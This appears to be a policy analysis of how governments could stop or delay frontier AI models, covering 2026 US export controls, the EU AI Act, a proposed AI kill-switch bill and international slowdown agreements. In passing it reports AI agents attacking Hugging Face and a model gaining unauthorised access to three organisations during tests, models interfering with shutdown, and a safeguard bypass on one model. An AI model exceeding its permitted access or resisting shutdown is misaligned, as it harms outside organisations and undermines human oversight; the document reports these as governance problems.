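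According to Felstead, the cleanest solution is a statute that compels developers to stop at specified thresholds, but it is also the least likely in the near term. It would remove most of the antitrust risk and bind companies that would never have volunteered. It would also cause the most damage if Congress chose a bad threshold, because no company could decide to ignore it.

These measures can work together. Agencies could issue guidance while Congress considered a narrow exemption, and the companies' experience with shared tests could show which thresholds were good enough to put into a statute. If a dangerous model appeared before any of this was ready, each company could still decide on its own to stop, but a government would need the legal power to order them all to stop.

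## Which government powers could stop or delay a model

A government can order a developer to stop only if the law covers what the developer is doing. The four relevant powers are demanding information, testing a model before release, blocking its release, and halting training or internal use. The United States and the European Union have parts of the first three, but neither has a clear power to halt training or internal use.

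| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | State laws require some reports; the federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises such as the White House Accord | The European Commission can demand documents and information |
| Test before release | Voluntary federal testing | The Commission can evaluate a model, but developers need no approval before release |
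| Block release | No law written for the purpose; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 | The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn |
| Halt training or internal use | No law written for the purpose | No express power, and the law exempts much research |

China has a stronger power over release. Its internet regulator requires safety evaluations and approval before a model reaches the public, and also requires political alignment, according to one expert in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026). The regulator can therefore use this power for censorship as well as safety.

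### The June 2026 executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

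Officials can use the 30 days to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before anyone else can use the model to attack them. They may need longer, since the government took about two months to coordinate its response to Claude Mythos, according to another of the Atlantic Council's experts. The administration had planned 90 days but cut the period to win over sceptical companies, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The article also notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have a model to themselves, so a powerful model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few favoured companies.

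The test measures only hacking ability. A model that greatly accelerated AI research would come under the order only if it was also good at hacking, and even then the developer could keep using it internally during the 30 days.

The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

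### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

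Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

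*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence.

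American and British officials had both tested Fable before its release, so a developer can take part in voluntary testing and still not know whether it may keep a model on sale. The testing doesn't prove that Fable was safe, because testers can miss a weakness.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". The episode lasted 18 days.

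The order was poorly suited to slowing AI research. It cut off hundreds of millions of people from the models, but Anthropic's American staff could still use them internally and train their successors. Blocking only a model's release can even widen the gap between the models a company has and those available to everyone else. It may also free computing power for research, because the company has fewer customers to serve.

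### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to sell its product. Trump's order says it does not create one, but OpenAI soon behaved as if one existed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying officials had asked it to limit the launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

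The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. A company can refuse a voluntary request, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its competitor's best models off the market. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar criticism in *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the result an involuntary system of licensing and prior approval. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

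Others think the order did too little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the plan for a government test of whether a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. But it disagrees with the order's decision to rule out making the system mandatory.

Both criticisms can be right. During that summer, the government had much of the practical power of a licensing authority without the usual rules. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the standard it has to meet, and it usually gets a decision by a deadline and can appeal. These developers had none of these protections. Two cases within a month are limited evidence of how the government treats later models, and its refusal to publish the framework makes better evidence hard to get.

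### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks these models pose.

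The AI Office's first important cases concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more. The Office's questions cover security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

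The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power to act on the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to attack other organisations.

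The Commission could instead treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this could apply even to internal research. The argument would be stronger if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe, because the developers would already have had duties concerning those models.

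The exemption is reasonable because researchers should not have to answer to a product regulator for every experiment, but it makes little sense when an experiment harms people outside the laboratory. Legislators could keep the exemption for contained research and remove it when a model acts on outsiders' systems or when a company relies on the model for its own work.

If the Commission wins, it can fine the developer and restrict its access to European customers, but it cannot directly shut down a training run in an American data centre. The commercial pressure would be substantial, but a company that expected to gain a decisive lead from its next model might accept these penalties.

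### Aviation-style testing or evaluation without a veto

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

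Aviation is a good comparison for regulating AI products, because a regulator can refuse to certify a new aircraft or ground one already in service. The comparison works less well inside an AI company, where a developer may use a model in its research long before release, whereas an aircraft carries no passengers while engineers are designing it. Amodei's June proposal concerned deployment, although he accepted that governments might soon need stricter measures. Regulators can reverse a release only while the developer still controls the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, so a government would have to act before publication.

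OpenAI's blueprint, published on the day of Trump's executive order, would make testing compulsory but give the testers no veto. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

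Favouritism is harder if the evaluator cannot veto a release, because officials have no permission to sell or withhold. Dean Ball argues that civilian and mostly unclassified testing also keeps evaluation from turning into licensing. But the blueprint is unclear about what happens if a developer wants to release a model that has failed the evaluation. It would preserve legal liability for severe harm, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But liability is a weak protection against a catastrophe, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage and the victims might not survive to sue.

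In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz expects that national security officials would act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not a law authorised them to. The events of June support this. Congress may therefore be choosing between a power with limits written into law and one that officials improvise, which is a good argument for giving regulators a narrow veto.

### Bills in Congress and the fate of state laws

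OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, which lawyers call preemption. A draft from the same week, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also includes preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the 269-page draft, and much of the early argument about it concerned preemption.

A single national standard would save developers from having to follow several slightly different state laws. It would also help with a problem that no state can handle alone, since a dangerous model affects people far beyond the state where its developer is based. But preemption could leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology expects the tests, definitions and qualified assessors for a federal system to take years. If preemption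 took effect in 2027, for example, it could cancel Illinois's compulsory audits before the first one in 2028.

Mowshowitz worries that if a federal law preempted state laws, the administration might enforce it selectively or not at all, and Congress might never return to the subject. Congress could avoid much of this risk by keeping each state requirement in force until an equivalent federal one was working. It could also limit preemption to state rules that duplicate federal ones.

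The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop inference and shut a model down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use them. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

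The bill's definition of an incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, and a model pursuing goals that nobody intended. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking cybersecurity tests when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the bill does not cover the incident that inspired it. The government could reply that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment. Congress should settle this in the text, since the EU is already having the same argument.

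The bill also applies to companies that make their technology available to others. The shutdown measures it lists concern running a model and do not mention training. The bill would help contain a product that had gone wrong, but it gives no clear authority over a secret model building its successor.

### Whether existing US law could compel a slowdown

The administration may prefer to use existing laws. Export law is the obvious candidate after June, but it fits poorly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis for the Fable order as "novel and uncertain". The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rule, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

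Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs. Existing rules count against this argument because they exclude object code (the form of a program that computers execute) from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the original program from it. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

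Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so they might cover answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. That theory is a stronger justification for blocking dangerous answers than for withdrawing a whole model. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

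Even under a broad reading of its powers, the Commerce Department could not stop American researchers from training a model in the United States. It could exclude their foreign colleagues, which might slow a company considerably, but Rozenshtein warns that this could remove some of the people needed to fix the model.

Other statutes have similar limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act, which helps the government obtain supplies for national defence, was the basis for President Biden's 2023 requirement that companies report large training runs. The Act might support a similar requirement again, but using it to limit production would be much harder to defend, because it is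 meant to increase production.

A court would probably also ask whether Congress had meant to grant such a large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could use an old statute to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A compulsory slowdown of the AI industry would surely be such a decision. The First Amendment could also be an obstacle if judges treat publishing a model's weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends that any licensing law include protections for speech either way.

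Existing law therefore looks adequate for a sudden interruption, especially if the company would rather negotiate than sue. It is a weak basis for slowing training at every frontier developer for months, which would almost certainly require Congress to pass a new law.

### Favouritism and the Pentagon dispute

A law that lets the government stop a dangerous model also lets it hurt a company it dislikes. Without banning anything, the government could approve one developer's models in a week and take three months over another's, which at the current pace is long enough for a competitor to release a better model. It could also slow every company except a favourite, and secrecy would make either abuse hard to prove. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back a model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or giving one political party early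 access before an election. The James Madison Institute adds that officials could demand concessions in return for approval, including restrictions on a model's output.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why these fears are reasonable. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the company insisted during contract negotiations in February 2026 that the Defense Department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts.

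Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

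The California ruling is the best evidence of a real danger of political abuse. The appeals ruling is also worrying, because its argument could justify excluding any developer, since all of them can influence their own models. A judge who defers to the government on security may therefore give little protection to a company officials have singled out.

The evidence about the Fable order is more mixed. Hegseth publicly welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to reject Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from this request that Anthropic was not the only company affected. The government still treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI received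 a request before launch and Anthropic received an order after launch. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Leaving the government without powers would also be risky, because developers would then decide how much danger the public should accept. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, more visibility into internal use and clearly defined powers to respond, all before the next major incident. Powers to investigate are the safest to grant first, because an official who misuses them can burden a company but cannot take its product off the market.

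### Safeguards

Safeguards can make a power to stop models harder to abuse. The export control episode offers a way to judge them:

| Safeguard | What it could have changed in June 2026 | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Commerce would have had to say what made Fable too dangerous and apply the same standard to other models | Companies can train models to pass a known test |
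| Written reasons and evidence | Anthropic could have checked the alleged flaw and answered the claim | Some details could help attackers |
| Expiry date | The order would have ended unless Commerce justified renewing it | A real danger may last longer |
| Fast judicial review | A judge could have examined the evidence within days | Judges may lack expertise or defer to the government |
| Report to Congress | Members of both parties could have asked whether politics played a part | The president's party may protect the president |

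Publishing the criteria would do the most to prevent favouritism, because outsiders could compare how the government treated similar models. Officials could publish the danger threshold and the general method but keep the exact test questions secret. They would also have to test every company's models, since a fair threshold doesn't prevent favouritism if only one developer has to meet it.

Court review helps a company only if it is fast. The Fable order faced a court challenge on 23 June, 11 days after Commerce issued it, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The appeals ruling in the Pentagon case came about seven months after the dispute began. At METR's rate, time horizons grow nearly fourfold in seven months, so a company could win its case and still have fallen behind the leading developers.

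The AI Kill Switch Act contains some of these protections. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The company would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go directly to a federal appeals court, and Congress would receive a report on every order. But the bill sets no expiration date for orders, and it counts the secretary's silence as a refusal. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

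A better law would split the decision between an official and a judge. The official could stop the release, internal use or training of a model for 30 days if an independent test or a reported incident met published criteria. A longer order would need approval from the judge, who could see classified evidence and consult independent technical advisers. The order would cover any other model that met the same criteria, so the government could not exempt a developer it favoured. It would also let the developer keep studying the model under supervision, since otherwise nobody could fix the problem.

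At METR's rate, the best models' time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days, so a mistaken order would set a company back but probably not ruin it. A president determined to ignore the law could still abuse this system, but a court, Congress and the independent testers would see it.

### The case for and against nationalisation

A government could also take over frontier development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect such powerful technology from foreign spies or manage the dangers of superintelligence.

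If a government nationalised all frontier AI development in its country under one public body, domestic companies would stop racing one another, and that body could pause training without an antitrust exemption. Its managers would not need to satisfy shareholders. Elected officials would answer for decisions that a few executives now make, and no private owner could keep inspectors out.

Nationalisation would make the government both developer and regulator, and the government might race against China as hard as the companies now race against one another. Military secrecy could shut out the independent researchers who find faults in models today. Strict security rules could exclude foreign researchers, as the Fable order did, and other researchers might leave rather than work for the state. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance had some effect because the Pentagon did not own Claude,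 but a nationalised company could not refuse a government request.

A president probably could not seize AI developers alone. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners fairly, which could cost trillions of dollars.

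The government could instead buy shares in AI companies, much as it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A minority stake would give the public some of the profits, but it would not by itself let the government stop a training run. It would also give the government a financial reason to favour the companies it partly owned.

Nationalisation is a much larger step than a temporary slowdown requires. A regulator with access to the companies and a narrow power to halt dangerous work could achieve most of the delay while leaving developers independent enough to challenge it in court. The case for public ownership would strengthen if companies repeatedly defied such orders, or if a model became too dangerous for any private company to hold. Congress would then need to put the project under several authorities, because a president who controlled the only frontier developer would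 have no competitor to restrain him and no outside company to regulate.

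## Agreements between countries

An American regulator would have no authority over a laboratory in China, however much power Congress gave it. Opponents of slowing AI development therefore argue that American restrictions would let China take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November 2026, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

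### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies depend partly on algorithms that Americans discovered and on distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The project also cites the risk that Chinese spies would steal whatever a faster race produced. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

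At METR's doubling time, a lead of four to eight months means American time horizons are about two to five times as long as Chinese ones. Outsiders can compare only released models, though, and companies in either country may have better ones in-house. The American advantage in compute is easier to see. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will spend on data centres worldwide. American companies would keep those clusters during a pause, which would help them regain any lead they lost.

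The estimate of a year depends on how much Chinese progress would slow without new American work to copy. At half speed, Chinese companies would need 12 months to close a six-month gap. At 80% of their speed, they would close a four-month gap in five months. They could also continue distilling existing American models, because the project's proposed pause lets companies keep serving customers. Distillation would help them reach the American level but not pass it.

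If security is weak, a lead in AI models is worth little because rivals can steal them. But a thief who copies a model does not get the data centres needed to run millions of copies of it, so the country with more chips keeps an advantage. Slowing AI development improves security only if companies use the time to protect their models, which a law could require.

Resuming development after a pause would take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and American officials would first have to notice that China was close to catching up. If noticing took another three months, a one-year lead would allow a pause of about six months. Companies that wanted to resume would also have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

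The project's reply therefore supports a slowdown of some months, or perhaps a year if its estimates are right. The project thinks the United States can gain at most about a year of time by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

### From a request to an agreement

Many people building these systems want governments to prepare for such an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter from July, has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Google DeepMind. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

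The letter does not ask any country to slow down, so a government that supported it would have no limit to break. A cynical government could join the research to learn how others find hidden data centres, then refuse to sign a treaty, but the other countries would still have the tools.

Several other proposals set out what countries would agree to do.

| Proposal | Aim | Members | Main terms | Duration | If it breaks down |
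|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Keep democracies ahead and coordinate safety rules | Democracies first, others later | Share chips with members and deny them to adversaries | Open-ended | Members sell to outsiders or race one another |
| Plan A | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 | The US and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip industries | Monitored data centres, open research and a shared ceiling on capability | More than a decade | Both sides destroy the chips added since the deal |
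| MIRI's draft agreement | Prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely | A coalition led by the US and China | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Indefinite | Training resumes on existing chips |
| One-month convention | Write treaties as an intelligence explosion begins | The US and other countries that pause | Pause while delegates negotiate | One month, unless extended | Development resumes with little lost |
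| Deterrence by sabotage | Stop any country from reaching superintelligence alone | No formal members | Each side threatens to sabotage a rival's project | As long as the threats are credible | Sabotage could lead to war |

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed the coalition in June 2026, in the essay where he called for aviation-style testing. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, adopt compatible safety rules and defend one another against AI attacks. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the benefits would eventually persuade every country to meet the coalition's standards and join.

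The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the idea of a coalition of democracies as Cold War logic. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) makes the more practical objection that a coalition cannot verify what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to accept rules they did not help write. A biological weapon designed with AI would still threaten those countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, included rivals. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI capability, and to give the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards.

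International agreements on AI face a gap in verification, and broad agreements can also take a long time to reach. Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. A small coalition of countries could agree on common tests for AI much sooner.

A rational defector inside the coalition would let its companies sell chips through intermediaries or rent computing power to excluded customers, while a rival outside it would build its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reported in July a consensus in China that more American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence while it tries to build its own. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If so, restrictions can still gain time, but they would reduce trust somewhat,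 because China would have to negotiate a slowdown with the countries trying to hold it back.

### Plan A

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, starts with the two main rivals, the United States and China. Their leaders delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In *Executive summary*, as the blogger hardlyworking1 describes it, countries first declare their compute and temporarily stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

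Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario that the blog's author helped write. In it, two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, and each moves its existing chips into data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Together they raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these systems work on alignment under heavy guard.

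China might accept the agreement because it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States might refuse because it would give up its lead and its companies would have to publish their best methods. The project replies that China may steal those methods anyway. The slowdown would also be less restrictive than it sounds, since the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year.

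A rational defector would hide some chips before the inspectors arrived and train a secret model on them. The project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly. To match what the whole stock of chips could do at the start, the country would need algorithms about 67 times as efficient, which is about six doublings. At the rate Carlsmith cites, one doubling every eight months, that would take about four years. It would take ten years if each doubling took about 20 months.

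Open research makes cheating easier to notice but also lets a secret project use every published improvement. Plan A is meant to limit this by getting more of its progress from additional chips and less from better algorithms. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers the alternative of letting companies publish only part of their research, which would protect some secrets but leave the public less able to judge whether a system was safe. It also considers keeping all algorithms secret, which would leave the public with no information for making that judgment.

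The project's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, and set a lower limit for post-training. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI. The draft allows for action against a country that continues dangerous development.

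The research ban matters because, under the training limit alone, a defector could have a small group of researchers look for more efficient algorithms, with experiments small enough to escape notice. The defector would do better this way than by training on an unmonitored cluster. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, and a cluster just below that size, running at half its theoretical speed, would need about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

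The draft gives such a group less to work with than Plan A does, because companies would not be training new models and publishing their methods. Inspectors could also check, without seeing anyone's algorithms, that large training runs had stopped. But researchers would lose the chance to study more capable systems under controlled conditions, and governments would have to police ideas as well as machines. Some scientists would probably move to countries outside the agreement, and others would object that the ban restricted free inquiry.

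Plan A includes a similar ban on large-scale AI research, but only for about six months in 2029. A government that liked MIRI's terms but doubted they could last might likewise use them as an emergency measure while it negotiated something more permanent.

### A one-month pause and convention

William MacAskill has outlined a much shorter pause, though he does not plan to develop the outline further. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for a month when an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting. A panel of experts would make that decision, guided by benchmarks, investment and economic data. Other countries could send delegates to a convention if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

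The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and problems it might cause soon afterwards, such as new weapons, automated armies and claims to resources in space. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter. He argues that a defined threshold would turn a gradual acceleration into an event that politicians could respond to, and that by the time it was reached, AI could help with the negotiations.

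A one-month pause is attractive mainly because countries would give up little. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of an American lead of four to eight months, and a country that cheated would gain only a month's progress. But a rational defector would probably attend the talks, sign the treaties and break them later, once it had a decisive lead. MacAskill acknowledges this problem and suggests that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement to develop AI jointly.

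A month is also very short for negotiating anything important. Iran and six world powers took about 20 months to turn an interim nuclear deal into a full one. The convention could work only if governments arrived with largely settled draft treaties. It would also be useless if AI progressed so fast that the important changes happened before the delegates met.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to reach superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already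 the default situation.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* distinguishes the prediction that states will sabotage one another from the argument that they should prepare to do it well. According to that argument, clear warnings and contingency plans would let both sides know which projects would provoke an attack. Development would then have to proceed on terms both could tolerate, which would slow it and prevent one country from dominating the others.

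Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and an attacked country can still retaliate. By comparison, an intelligence explosion driven by better software might produce no visible change. A rational defector would spread its research over many sites, protect them well and avoid ordering suspicious quantities of chips. A cyberattack on its research might also achieve little, since developers could restart from saved copies.

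A country that expected to lose the AI race might attack first. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) unrealistic and argues that the race strengthens the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure. It proposes instead making AI systems harder to disable. That would protect against a hasty attack, but it would also protect a country that was secretly racing.

Governments will still be able to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they adopt sabotage as a strategy, so each country has some reason to avoid alarming the others. But if governments relied on sabotage instead of an agreement, they would have to guess which projects are dangerous and which attacks a rival would treat as war.

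### When an agreement breaks down

A slowdown of several years may outlast the governments that agreed to it. Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents from arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years in practice before the United States left.

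If an AI agreement collapsed, the race might resume at a faster pace than before, because countries could use chips they had built in the meantime. The AI Futures Project calls this stock of compute "dry tinder". At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, a company would have about ten times as much compute after three years and more than a hundred times as much after six. Research would not speed up in proportion, since some of it depends on new ideas and on experiments that take time. Even so, governments would have less time to react than if they had never signed the agreement.

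Whether to take that risk depends on how dangerous the race already is. Let $R_r$ be the risk of catastrophe from racing now, $R_a$ the risk under an agreement that holds, and $R_c$ the risk if it collapses. The agreement lowers the overall risk when its chance of holding, *p*, satisfies

$$p>\frac{R_c-R_r}{R_c-R_a}$$

The AI Futures Project uses 75% as an example of the risk from full-speed development. If racing now carries that risk, a lasting agreement would reduce it to 15%, and a collapsed agreement would raise it to 85%, then making the agreement lowers the overall risk as long as it has more than about a 14% chance of holding. For someone who puts the three risks at 20%, 10% and 35%, that chance would have to be above 60%. People who think the race is very dangerous can therefore reasonably support an agreement that others consider too fragile.

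Safety research during the slowdown would lower the risk after an agreement collapsed, as would having fewer new chips. An agreement could limit chip production from the start, but this would also restrict the supply of useful AI to everyone else. Under Plan A, countries would keep producing chips, but if the deal broke down, each side would destroy those added since it began. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war.

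In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. He also argues that vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive an attack, so their owner can wait to check whether a warning is real, but the owner of a vulnerable data centre may feel it must act before losing it.

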